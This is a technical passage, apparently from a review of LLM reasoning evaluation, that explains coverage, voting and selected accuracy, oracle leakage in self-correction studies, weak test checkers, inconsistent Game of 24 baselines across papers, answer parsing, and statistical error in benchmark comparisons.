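Voting is one way of selecting an answer, so voted accuracy is a special case of selected accuracy. When a user receives only one answer, selected accuracy measures how often that answer is correct, whatever the coverage.

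Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reported three such scores for one version of Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that they wrote by hand. One sample solved 37.7% of the problems. With 100 samples per problem, submitting the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and at least one sample passed the tests in 77.5%. Chen and colleagues describe this last score, coverage, as what an oracle would achieve if it knew the tests and picked the best sample. Selecting by log-probability gained about 7 percentage points over a single sample, compared with about 40 for the oracle.

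### Estimating coverage

To measure coverage over k samples, Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n for each question, counted the c right ones, and calculated how often a random choice of k from the n would include at least one right answer. Drawing only k samples and checking whether any is right is simpler, but it gives only a yes or no per question, so the result varies a lot between runs.

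There are C(n, k) ways to choose k samples from n. Of these, C(n − c, k) use only wrong samples. The estimate is therefore

coverage = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all questions. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 possible choices, and 56 of them miss both right samples. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Multiplying the chances of drawing a wrong sample each time gives the same result: 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 22%. Software usually works with a product like this, because the binomial coefficients become enormous at n = 200, the number Chen and colleagues used.

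The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions. The n samples are independent, so the probability that any given k of them are all wrong is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, where p is the model's true chance of success. Averaging over every set of k samples doesn't change that expected value.

Putting the observed share c/n into the formula 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> underestimates coverage on average. In the example, it gives 67% instead of 78%. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the true p is 0.2, coverage over five samples is 67.2%. Over many sets of ten samples, the unbiased estimates average 67.2% and estimates from this formula average 59.4%.

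The formula applies only to independent samples for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that instead set n to the number of test cases run on one program. A program that passes nine of ten tests would score 100% at k = 2, even though it is wrong. The formula also doesn't apply to successive rounds of debate or revision, because each answer depends on earlier ones.

### When more samples help coverage and hurt the vote

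Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5. The remaining 0.2 is spread over so many other answers that the same one almost never comes up twice.

| Samples | Single-sample accuracy | Voted accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 30% | 24% | 97% |
| 100 | 30% | about 1% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a model sometimes answers a question correctly but gives one particular wrong answer more often. As it draws more samples, coverage (the chance that at least one sample is correct) approaches 100%, while voted accuracy (the chance that the most common answer is correct) approaches 0. Depending on which metric it reports, a paper could use the same outputs to claim that sampling nearly solves the question or that it makes the model useless.

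In Wang and colleagues' binomial model of voting, where each question has a fixed chance p of a right answer, the vote succeeds if at least half of the n samples are right:

P(vote is right) = Σ<sub>k ≥ n/2</sub> C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>.

As the number of samples n grows, the probability that the majority vote is correct tends to 1 if p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is above 0.5, and to 0 if p is below 0.5. Convergence is slow when p is near 0.5. For a whole test, Wang and colleagues let p vary between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Average accuracy can then rise smoothly and level off below 100%, much like the curves they measured, even though accuracy on each question tends to 0 or 1.

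The 50% threshold is correct only if all wrong samples give the same answer. If they differ, an answer can win with less than half of the votes. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and ten wrong ones have 0.07 each, the accuracy of the vote approaches 100% as samples are added, whereas under the binomial model it would fall to 0. Wang and colleagues extend their model to several possible answers, but the sum in their formula still starts at half of the votes. Their plot is labelled with the chance that the right answer is the most frequent, which is the correct condition.

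The formula also counts a tie as a success. With two samples and p = 0.4, it gives 64%, while a real vote that keeps the earlier answer in a tie gets 40%.

Whether a large vote picks the right answer therefore depends on the gap in probability between that answer and the most likely wrong one. If their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.25, the vote needs about 600 samples for the right answer to be ahead with 95% probability. Wang and colleagues also show accuracy falling with more samples on a set of questions, but they chose questions where the right answer was not the majority answer, so a decline was almost guaranteed.

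As the number of samples grows, voted accuracy on a test approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one, leaving aside exact ties. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that this limit depends only on the model's distribution of answers, so a larger budget can't raise it. The paper also covers weighted voting, in which a reward model (a model trained to score answers) weights each vote. If right answers score higher on average, the limit is higher than for a plain vote. In the example above, the right answer would win if right answers scored 0.9 on average and the popular wrong one 0.5, since 0.3 × 0.9 is more than 0.5 × 0.5, but it would still lose if right answers averaged only 0.6.

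### From coverage to a submitted answer

If a method must submit one of its samples, it can succeed only when at least one is right. Hence

selected accuracy = coverage × chance of selecting a right answer when one is present.

Yang and colleagues use this identity to find out where a method loses its right answers. The identity doesn't hold for methods that write a new final answer, such as revision, because the new answer can be right even if every earlier one was wrong.

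Yang and colleagues had five models each write three programs for each of 100 programming tasks, and the same model then read its programs and picked one. They later applied other selection rules to the saved programs, so only the selection could change the score. At least one program was right in 457 of the 500 combinations of model and task.

| Selection rule | Right submissions, of 500 | Share of the 457 covered cases |
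|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 376 | 82% |
| Model judge, keeping the first completed program if it fails | 437 | 96% |
| Public tests | 453 | 99% |

A single answer per task had solved 419 tasks, so the original version made the extra samples look harmful. But most of the loss came from failing to choose any program. In 64 of the 81 cases where a correct program was available but not submitted, the method made no valid choice, for example because the judge never named a program. In 44 cases, all the saved programs were correct and the method still failed to submit one. Keeping a completed program as a fallback fixes such failures without more model calls.

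In the 98 cases with both right and wrong programs, the judge submitted a right one 61 times and the judge with the fallback 78 times. Choosing by the public tests, which are the examples supplied with each problem, did so 94 times, so the tests did more than rescue lost submissions. Several programs often tied for the top test score, but they were usually all right or all wrong, so it rarely mattered which one the rule selected.

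Yang and colleagues devised these replays after the main run, and they added part of the fallback rule after inspecting a failure. That part changed only one of the 500 results. The public tests are available to anyone attempting the task, and the hidden tests only graded the chosen program, so a deployed system could have scored 453 with these programs. Mathematics problems come without public tests. On those problems, voting produced the right answer in 182 of the 209 covered cases, and the judge with the fallback did so in 186.

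### Oracle leakage

A method can also use the answer key while it runs. If it checks each attempt against the true answer and retries only when the attempt is wrong, it can never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Its accuracy is then its coverage, the share of questions that at least one attempt gets right, even if the feedback between attempts is useless. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each independent attempt would score 94% with three attempts.

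Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) first warned about this problem in self-correction research in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They found that earlier studies, including the one that introduced Reflexion, had used the correct answers to guide self-correction. They then ran up to two rounds of self-correction with and without the correct answers, on tests including CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

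| Model and test | First answer | Corrected, with oracle | Corrected, without oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Accuracy rose in every row with the oracle and fell in every row without it. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

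The CommonSenseQA gains are less impressive than they look. Each question has five options, so making two different random guesses among the other four would correct half of the wrong answers. This would raise accuracy to 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 91.0% for GPT-4. Self-correction did less than two points better than guessing for GPT-3.5, and worse than guessing for GPT-4.

The drop to 41.8% is partly due to the prompt, which told the model to find problems with its answer. With more neutral wording, GPT-4 Turbo fell only from 84.0% to 83.0%. These models all date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models correct themselves, but the flaw in the oracle comparison doesn't depend on the model.

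Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in Reflexion with GPT-4. Reflexion beat self-consistency by a large margin when an oracle decided whether to retry, but the advantage disappeared when GPT-4 decided, a result they describe as only slightly better than random guessing. GPT-4's difficulty in recognising wrong answers may explain this. In a separate test on GSM8K, it accepted 99% of right answers but recognised only 16% of wrong ones, so a loop that relied on it would usually accept a wrong answer instead of retrying.

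Wang and colleagues recommend comparing methods that use an oracle only with other methods that use one. For repeated sampling, that means using coverage as the baseline instead of a vote. Mirzaei avoided the problem by giving no method access to the true answer.

Outside feedback from program tests, calculators and search engines is not leakage, because a deployed system can also use these tools. Huang and colleagues encourage their use. Evaluators can check for leakage by asking, at every point where a method selects, stops or retries, whether the information it uses there would exist for a new question.

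### Lucky guesses

Even without leakage, random guessing can produce high coverage when there are many samples. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a single-sample accuracy of 0.1%, but its coverage would be 64% over 1,024 samples and practically 100% over 13,312. On multiple-choice questions with four options, ten random guesses give 94% coverage.

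In Wu and colleagues' test with 13,312 samples on the 2025 AIME, for example, the extra samples at first seemed to solve more problems. But GPT-5 read the tested model's reasoning alongside human-written solutions and rejected all of these successes as guesses.

In their main experiments, they applied this check only to AIME problems that a model had answered correctly in at most 32 of 1,024 samples. This limit is sensible because a few lucky answers hardly matter on a problem that the model often solves. But GPT-5 can make mistakes, and when only one or two samples have the right answer, one mistake can change whether the problem counts as solved.

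Wu and colleagues used GPT-5 in this way only for AIME. On Hi-ToM, which asks what characters in a story believe, an answer counted as right only if the model had inferred every belief correctly at every step. Even so, coverage over 1,024 samples was 71.5% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 37.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They note that weaker models sometimes solve these questions for spurious reasons, so guessing may still partly explain the smaller model's large lead, though they didn't test this.

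### Checkers that accept wrong answers

A program is much harder to guess than a number, but a wrong program can still pass the tests. In one HumanEval task, the program has to return only the positive numbers from a list. One generated solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that such false positives limit what repeated sampling can achieve. Suppose each sample is right with probability a, wrong but accepted with probability f, and rejected otherwise. A method that submits the first accepted sample, with at most k attempts, is right with probability

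a / (a + f) × [1 − (1 − a − f)<sup>k</sup>].

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave the first unchanged. With a = 0.3 and f = 0.1, accuracy is 74.5% after ten attempts and can never exceed 75%, although coverage is already 97% after ten. A model that is right 80% of the time on its first try would be more accurate, however many attempts the weaker model makes.

Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of two programming benchmarks to accept or reject programs, then graded the accepted ones with much larger sets of tests. Weaker models had more false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger sets. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

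They also calculated the best limit on attempts when wrong submissions are penalized. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a set amount, and submitting nothing scored 0. With a loss of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. On a single task with fixed probabilities, extra attempts would either always help or always hurt. Across many tasks, a limit helps because models solve the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. With smaller losses, some models did best with far more attempts.

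The success of public tests in Yang and colleagues' replays is consistent with this limit. The tests were used to choose among only three programs, and the 99% counts only cases in which one of the three was right. If the models had kept sampling until a program passed, wrong programs would have had more chances to pass.

Weak tests also inflate coverage when they determine which answers count as correct. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, so some of the 77.5% of problems counted as solved by Codex with 100 samples may be false positives. Drawing more samples per problem makes the inflation worse because wrong programs get more chances to pass.

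### When coverage is a fair measure

Coverage is a fair measure of a method's accuracy if the deployed system can run a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer. A proof checker is the clearest example, since it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, though the formal statement still has to express the intended theorem. If the checker rejects some valid proofs, the method needs more samples, but it doesn't submit a wrong proof. The equation checker for the Game of 24 is just as reliable. The compute used for all the samples and checks still counts toward the budget.

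*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) argues that higher coverage directly improves performance on formal proofs and programming. For programming, this depends on which tests are available. The paper reports that an open model fixed 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one sample and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. But SWE-bench grades each fix with tests based on the original developers' repair, and someone facing a new bug wouldn't normally have such tests. The 56% is therefore coverage, while the 43% is the accuracy of a submitted answer, so the comparison shows that the open model could produce correct fixes for more problems, but not that it could identify them.

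Without a reliable checker, coverage is only an upper limit on the accuracy that better selection could achieve, but it still helps in deciding what to improve. If coverage is 90% and the accuracy of the selected answers is 60%, a better selector could add up to 30 points. If both are close to 60%, the method needs better candidates. *Large Language Monkeys* found that accuracy when selecting by voting or with reward models stopped improving much after several hundred samples, even as coverage continued to rise.

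## Why does accuracy mean different things on different tasks?

Every benchmark has its own rule for deciding whether an answer is right. The rule also affects which methods can run. A majority vote needs software that can detect when two answers are the same, and a search that retries needs a way to check an attempt.

### Numbers, formulas and options

GSM8K has the simplest scoring rule. Every answer is one number, and a program compares it with the answer key. This suits voting, because the program can compare the samples' answers in the same way to find which ones agree.

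Formulas are harder to compare. On MATH-500, a model can write one half as 1/2, as 0.5 or as a typeset fraction. If a program treats these as different answers, it marks some right answers wrong and also splits their votes in a majority vote. Suppose the right answer is one half, and seven samples give 1/2 twice, 0.5 twice and 2 three times. Then 2 wins the vote, even though four of the seven samples are right. Mirzaei's program removes common differences in typesetting, then counts two answers as the same if their text is identical or their numbers are equal.

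Mirzaei also tested the grader. For each of the 1,319 GSM8K and 500 MATH-500 test items, a script put the correct answer into an artificial response in six versions, with changes such as extra spaces, a final full stop or a different typesetting command for fractions. The grader accepted all of them. Mirzaei's conclusion that any remaining failures are the model's is slightly too strong, because every version starts from the wording of the answer key. The test doesn't show whether the grader would accept x(x + 1) when the key has x² + x, or whether it accepts wrong answers.

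Multiple-choice answers are easy to check against the key, but random guessing scores 25% on average with four options. The format also limits how much voting can help. When the answer is an open-ended number, a correct answer that appears in only 20% of samples can still win a vote over many samples if the wrong answers are scattered. With four options, a correct answer chosen in 20% of samples loses, because the other three share the remaining 80% and at least one of them must get about 27% or more.

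Accuracy also depends on the answer format. *Reason from Future* (2025) introduces a method that alternates between working forwards from the question and backwards from the goal. The paper counts a multiple-choice answer as wrong unless the model outputs the correct option, even if its explanation is correct. Mirzaei avoided multiple choice because a method can beat chance without a correct derivation.

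### Programs and essays

Programming benchmarks run each program against hidden tests. Voting has no simple form for programs, but methods that run code during the search have an advantage. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents LATS, which has the model write a few tests of its own, searches for programs that pass them, and submits the program with the highest value to the real tests. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 scored 83.8% with LATS and 46.9% with chain of thought. This is a fair use of feedback because the real tests only graded the submitted program, but the result is little evidence about tasks where a model can't run its answer.

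Researchers often have a second model judge essays using a rubric, but a point from such a judge doesn't represent a fixed difference in quality. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the coherence of passages from 1 to 10, and tree search scored 0.63 points higher than chain of thought. Cai, Zhao and colleagues repeated the task with 50 new sets of sentences in *T² of Thoughts* (2024). They found that the ten-point scale gave too many similar scores, so they asked GPT-4 for a score from 0 to 100 and told it to aim for an average of 50. The averages for the four methods were between 62 and 71. Tree search scored 2.7 points higher than chain of thought, less than half of the original lead when converted to the 100-point scale.

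Results also depend on which qualities the rubric scores. In *Chain or tree?* (2025), Tang and Wu had GPT-4o compare their method's answers with those of a tree search, where both methods had access to retrieved documents. On biology questions, their method won 83.2% of comparisons for comprehensiveness but 65.6% for accuracy. Their method merges several lines of thought into one answer, which plausibly improves comprehensiveness more than accuracy.

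Majority voting, the strongest baseline, is also unavailable when the task is to write prose that a judge scores. As Mirzaei points out, essays have no majority answer, so the alternative to self-criticism is something weaker, such as picking a draft arbitrarily. Self-criticism may well beat that. It also has more room to help, because an essay can improve in many small ways, whereas revising a single number can only make it right or wrong. Mirzaei's negative results for self-correction in mathematics therefore don't carry over to writing.

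### Partial credit and final states

Partial credit can reverse a ranking of methods even when their outputs stay the same. Question-answering benchmarks often report exact match alongside F1, which measures the word overlap between the answer and the key. If the key is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "the physicist Marie Curie", two of the answer's four words are in the key, so precision is 50%. The answer contains both of the key's words, so recall is 100%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 67%, while exact match is 0.

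Tang and Wu report both exact match and F1 for GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Tree search beat chain of thought with worked examples on exact match, 26.7% to 25.5%, but lost on F1, 36.8% to 37.6%. The gaps are small, but a paper could report a win for either method by including only the measure that favors it.

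Some benchmarks grade the state in which a model leaves its environment. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model has to find and buy a product that fits a description. The average score gives credit for each requirement the purchase meets, while the success rate counts only purchases that meet all of them. Zhou and colleagues list these results:

| Method | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
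| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 38.0% |
| A model fine-tuned for web tasks | 67.5 | 45.0% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

LATS's purchases matched the description more closely on average, but the fine-tuned model bought exactly the right product more often. Which is better depends on whether a nearly right purchase is any use to the customer.

Grading by final state favours methods that can undo their actions. LATS made up to 30 attempts per description and received the shop's score after a failed attempt. This works in a simulation that can return to an earlier page, but in a real shop the first purchase would already have cost money. Feedback from the environment can also reveal whether a submitted answer is correct, as in the set-up Zhou and colleagues openly used for HotpotQA. Tree search reached 55% exact match there and self-consistency 38%, but self-consistency chooses its answer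 by vote and cannot use that feedback.

When a paper scores the same task in several ways, the scores are easy to mix up. In *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023), Mo and Xin added a measure of uncertainty to tree search and tested it on crosswords, scoring letters, words and whole puzzles. Their method completed 15% of puzzles and ordinary tree search completed 12%. When each method was scored on the best grid it had visited, the figures were 29% and 21%. Another table, meant to show what each new component adds, starts at 15% with neither component and ends at 29% with both. But these are the full method's scores without and with the best-grid rule. The components therefore appear to add 14 percentage points, when the gain over ordinary tree search is 3 points without that rule and 8 with it.

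### The Game of 24 in nine papers

The Game of 24 scores reported in different papers come from quite different tests, even though a few lines of code can check any equation.

*Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023), which has the model carry out a whole search in one long output, used the same 100 hard puzzles as Yao and colleagues. Mo and Xin also used them, as did *Reason from Future*. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Everything of Thoughts* (2023), drew 137 puzzles at random, from easy to hard. *Forest-of-Thought* (2024), which runs several search trees and combines their answers, used the 95 puzzles left after removing duplicates and unsolvable ones. Yang, Lian and Li used the same 95 in *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Cai and colleagues generated 50 new puzzles, and Tang and Wu drew 100 at random.

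In the table, a valid equation equals 24 and uses each of the four numbers once. The two percentages are the baseline scores each paper lists for chain of thought and tree search.

| Paper | Puzzles | Model | Counts as solved | Chain / tree | Source of the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 100 hard | GPT-4 | valid equation | 4.0% / 74% | own runs |
| *Algorithm of Thoughts* | same 100 | GPT-4 | valid equation | 4.0% / 69% | presented as own runs; 4.0% equals the original, 69% equals Yao's later rerun |
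| Mo and Xin | same 100 | Llama 2 70B | valid equation | 3% / 56% | own runs |
| *Reason from Future* | same 100 | Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 | valid equation | 3% / 74% | GPT-4; tree figure equals the original |
| Ding and colleagues | 137 random | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 | valid equation | 4.4% / 60.6% | own runs (GPT-4 shown) |
| *Forest-of-Thought* | 95 | Llama 3 8B in component tests | valid equation; search stops at a true solution | 4.4% / 74% | equal to figures from two earlier papers |
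| Yang, Lian and Li | same 95 | Mistral 7B | valid equation | 4.4% / 74% | equal to *Forest-of-Thought*'s |
| Cai and colleagues | 50 new | GPT-4 | reaches 24 | 4.0% / 74% | equal to the original; the text gives 72% for the tree |
| Tang and Wu | 100 random | GPT-4o-mini | output includes a valid equation | 28% / 36% | own runs |

Chain of thought scores between 3% and 4.4% in eight of the papers and 28% in the ninth, by Tang and Wu. They used a newer model, a random selection of puzzles and a looser scoring rule, under which an output with several attempts could pass if one of them was valid. Their figures don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the higher score.

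A more serious problem is that *Forest-of-Thought* copies its baselines, so its comparison combines three test sets. It lists 10.22% for direct answers, 4.38% for chain of thought and 85.40% for Ding and colleagues' method, which all match Ding and colleagues' GPT-4 results to the second decimal. A score of 4.38% is 6 puzzles out of 137. One run on 95 puzzles can't produce it, since 4 puzzles would be 4.21% and 5 would be 5.26%. The 74% for tree search comes from the original 100 hard puzzles, and *Forest-of-Thought*'s own 96.84% is 92 out of 95.

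Yang, Lian and Li repeat most of these figures, rounded, and say they ran all experiments on Mistral 7B, a small open model. If the figures are copies, as they appear to be, the table compares a small model using the new method with GPT-4 using the old ones. In that case, the most informative comparison is with *Forest-of-Thought*, which they ran themselves. It solved 93.7% of the puzzles, six fewer than their method, which solved all of them.

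The copied figures also include a self-consistency baseline that couldn't work, because Ding and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every call, including its ten samples. Ten greedy chains for one puzzle are nearly identical, so voting among them changes almost nothing, and self-consistency scored exactly the same as a single chain with both GPT-4 (4.38%) and GPT-3.5 (2.19%). The two later papers list the same 4.38% (or 4.4%) as the result of ten samples. Voting does work poorly in this game, but readers could easily mistake this figure for evidence of that.

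A single run on 50 puzzles can only produce scores that are multiples of 2%, so the 7.3% for direct answers in Cai and colleagues' table can't come from one. The 72% in their text could, since it equals 36 out of 50, and it is probably their own result for tree search. If so, their method, which scored 80% (40 out of 50), solved four more puzzles than tree search.

Results reported under the same name can also differ in how much help the language model gets from outside. Ding and colleagues trained a small neural network on the other 1,225 puzzles from the website and used it to guide a search. The language model then checked and used the search's result. Without any language model, the network's search solved 62.8% of the test puzzles, slightly more than GPT-4 solved with tree search. In *Forest-of-Thought*'s component tests with Llama 3 8B, adding a correction step raised accuracy from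 10.6% to 60.2% without changing the reported number of model calls. For this game, that step includes programmed rules, such as checking that the remaining numbers follow from the given ones.

Mo and Xin's design is better because they reran every baseline on the same model and puzzles. Their method scored 65% and ordinary tree search scored 56%. However, their method sampled 20 times to estimate the uncertainty at each step, so it probably used more compute. *Reason from Future* also includes one direct comparison, with cumulative reasoning, which builds up intermediate results one at a time. With Llama 3 8B and a search width of five, cumulative reasoning solved 19% and the paper's own method solved 89%. This comparison is much more informative than the paper's comparison of Llama 3 8B with GPT-4 baselines.

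### Reading the answer

A grading program first has to find the answer in the model's output. The prompt asks the model to put its answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and Mirzaei's program takes the contents of the last box. If there is no box, it takes the text after "the answer is", or, if that phrase is missing too, the last number in the output. A boxed formula can contain several layers of braces, so a simple search pattern can return nothing for a correct answer.

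*Algorithm of Thoughts* shows how much accuracy can depend on whether the model has to write out the final answer. Its search solved 71% of the puzzles when the model had to write the final equation itself, which measures what a user would receive. In another 7%, the model found a solution but then wrote it down wrongly or carried on searching. Manually counting these cases as correct raised the score to 78%, which measures the search alone, and increased the method's lead over tree search from 2 points to 9. A further 9% of puzzles failed because the output reached its length limit.

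Length limits affect some methods more than others. With Mirzaei's limit of 1,024 tokens per call, single-attempt methods lost up to 16% of their answers on MATH-500, while best-of-N and debate lost well under 1%. The 16% loss occurred with Reflexion on the smallest of the three Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters). On GSM8K, the program could read every answer.

Part of the gain from multiple attempts can therefore come from having more chances to finish within the limit. Suppose a model is right in 70% of the answers it finishes, and the limit cuts off 15% of its attempts at random. Making one attempt per problem scores 59.5%. Making eight and submitting any finished one scores almost exactly 70%, without any improvement in reasoning. The effect is smaller in practice, because the limit tends to cut off attempts at the same long problems repeatedly.

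Leaving out the questions with unreadable answers can change the conclusions, as it did for best-of-N with the 7-billion-parameter model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it changed the result for a prompt that asks for a plan before the solution. On all 150 MATH-500 questions, this prompt scored 4.9 points above the self-consistency curve, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the 101 questions to which every method and every baseline chain gave a readable answer, the difference was 8.5 points and statistically significant.

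A limit on input length caused a less visible error. Mirzaei's server at first allowed 4,096 tokens per request, and best-of-N's final prompt, which contains all eight solutions, sometimes exceeded that. As a result, 151 requests failed, mostly on harder questions with long solutions. With the smallest model, best-of-N had results for only 78 of the 150 MATH-500 questions. Chain of thought scored 67.9% on those 78 and 47.3% on the full set, so best-of-N would have been scored on much easier questions. Mirzaei raised the limit and ran the missing questions.

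Mirzaei also found a scoring error that reversed the result for best-of-N. The analysis program took a majority vote whenever a record contained several answers. This is correct for debate but wrong for best-of-N, where the model picks one answer. Scored by majority vote, best-of-N was 0.3 to 3.2 points above the self-consistency curve in the four settings tested by then. When scored on the model's actual choices, it was below the curve in all four, and significantly so in three.

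The results otherwise looked normal, and Mirzaei noticed the error only because best-of-N's scores matched majority voting's to the decimal place. A second program, written afterwards, recalculated the results from the stored outputs, and its figures matched the first program's in all 96 checks. It used the same grader, so it could detect errors in combining the answers but not in reading them. Both kinds of check require keeping the raw outputs, which Mirzaei published.

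### Averaging over tasks

Papers often combine several benchmarks into one average, and the ranking can depend on how they do it. *Reason from Future* reports these scores for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Benchmark | Questions | Chain of thought | Cumulative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 87.2% | 87.7% |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 92.1% | 83.7% |
| ASDiv | 2,096 | 88.0% | 91.9% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 74.6% | 78.2% |
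| Average of the four scores | | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Share of all questions | 4,915 | 87.3% | 87.7% |

Cumulative reasoning is better on three of the four benchmarks, but its average is slightly lower because it scores more than eight points worse on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. Weighting each benchmark by its number of questions, as in the last row, puts it ahead, mainly because ASDiv is the largest. Both averages are correct, but neither shows the most useful result, that the method helps on most of these benchmarks and hurts on one of the easiest.

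An average can also mix different scoring rules. Yang, Lian and Li average exact match on four benchmarks with F1 on two. On this average, AFlow, a method that searches for a good sequence of model calls, scores 76.1%, ahead of *Forest-of-Thought* (75.9%) and self-consistency (75.5%). Its lead comes entirely from the two F1 benchmarks, because on the four exact-match benchmarks it scores 80.5%, behind *Forest-of-Thought* (82.4%) and self-consistency (82.1%).

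Chance-corrected scores put multiple-choice and open questions on a more similar scale. The usual formula is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which gives 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect score. On LogiQA, a four-option logic test in *Reason from Future*, chain of thought's 41.8% becomes 22.4%, so most of its apparent accuracy is no better than guessing would achieve.

The correction for guessing can also reverse a ranking. Suppose method A scores 60% on a four-option test and 50% on open questions, while method B scores 69% and 40%. A has the higher raw average, 55% to 54.5%. After correction, the multiple-choice scores become 46.7% and 58.7%, and B has the higher average, 49.3% to 48.3%. Dividing by 0.75 increases every difference on the multiple-choice test by a third, which gives that test more influence on the ranking.

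Chance correction shows how far a score is above guessing, but it doesn't make points on different benchmarks equivalent. It also assumes that a model without the right answer guesses evenly among the options, while models often favour a particular wrong option or give no readable one. Reporting each benchmark separately avoids choosing weights. If a paper also gives an average, the average is easiest to interpret when all its benchmarks use the same scoring rule and the paper states the weights.

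## How large must a difference be before it can be trusted?

Two methods can score differently by chance even when they use the same budget, temperature and scoring rule. The scores might have changed if the researchers had drawn a different set of questions, or if the model had answered the same questions differently in a second run.

### The error in one score

If a method answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

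√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true accuracy over all questions of the same kind. At 50% accuracy, it is 5 percentage points for 100 questions and 9 points for a 30-question contest. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a score of 50% on 100 questions is compatible with a true accuracy of 40% to 60%, and the same score on 30 questions is compatible with 32% to 68%.

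Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits this error into its two sources. If x is the model's chance of getting a particular question right, and the model answers each question K times, the squared standard error is

(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] / K) / n.

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the randomness of the answers. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the terms are 1/12 and 1/6 for a single answer per question, so the answers contribute two-thirds of the variance. Sampling four answers per question halves the total, but reducing the one-third that comes from the choice of questions requires more questions.

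Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and x is again spread evenly at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right every time. The variance for one answer per question is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so drawing more answers per question no longer reduces it.

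The formula also assumes that questions are independent. MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems translated into several languages. When Miller took this into account, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. For the same reason, sixteen chains for each of 150 questions aren't 2,400 independent results.

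### Two methods on the same questions

When two methods answer the same questions, each question is a win, a loss or a tie for the first method. With w wins and l losses, the difference in accuracy is (w − l) / n, and its standard error is

√(w + l − (w − l)² / n) / n.

Suppose a method wins 20 of 150 questions and loses 10. It leads by 6.7 points with a standard error of 3.6, so the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 13.7.

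If a reader knew only that the two accuracies were 70% and 63.3%, the interval for the difference would run from −4.0 to 17.3 percentage points. Pairing the results by question narrows the interval because hard questions tend to lower both scores. When a paper publishes only the two accuracies, readers can calculate only the wider interval.

An exact test uses only the 30 questions on which the methods disagree. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about 10% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. A split of 21 to 9 would give 4%, so the result on a single question can determine whether a paper reports a significant gain.

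With this test, five wins and no losses give a p-value of 6%, and six wins and no losses give 3%. So when each method gives one answer per question, a lead of fewer than six questions is never significant at the 5% level, however large the benchmark. Six questions are 4 percentage points on a benchmark of 150 questions, 6 on one of 100 and 20 on a contest of 30.

Counting wins doesn't work for a comparison with the self-consistency curve, where each question has a fractional score averaged over many votes. Mirzaei used bootstrap resampling instead:

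1. Draw 150 questions at random from the 150 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the difference between the method and the baseline on the drawn questions.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

If the bootstrap draws whole questions, the two methods' results on each question stay paired. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, because the formula is enough.

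### Testing many methods

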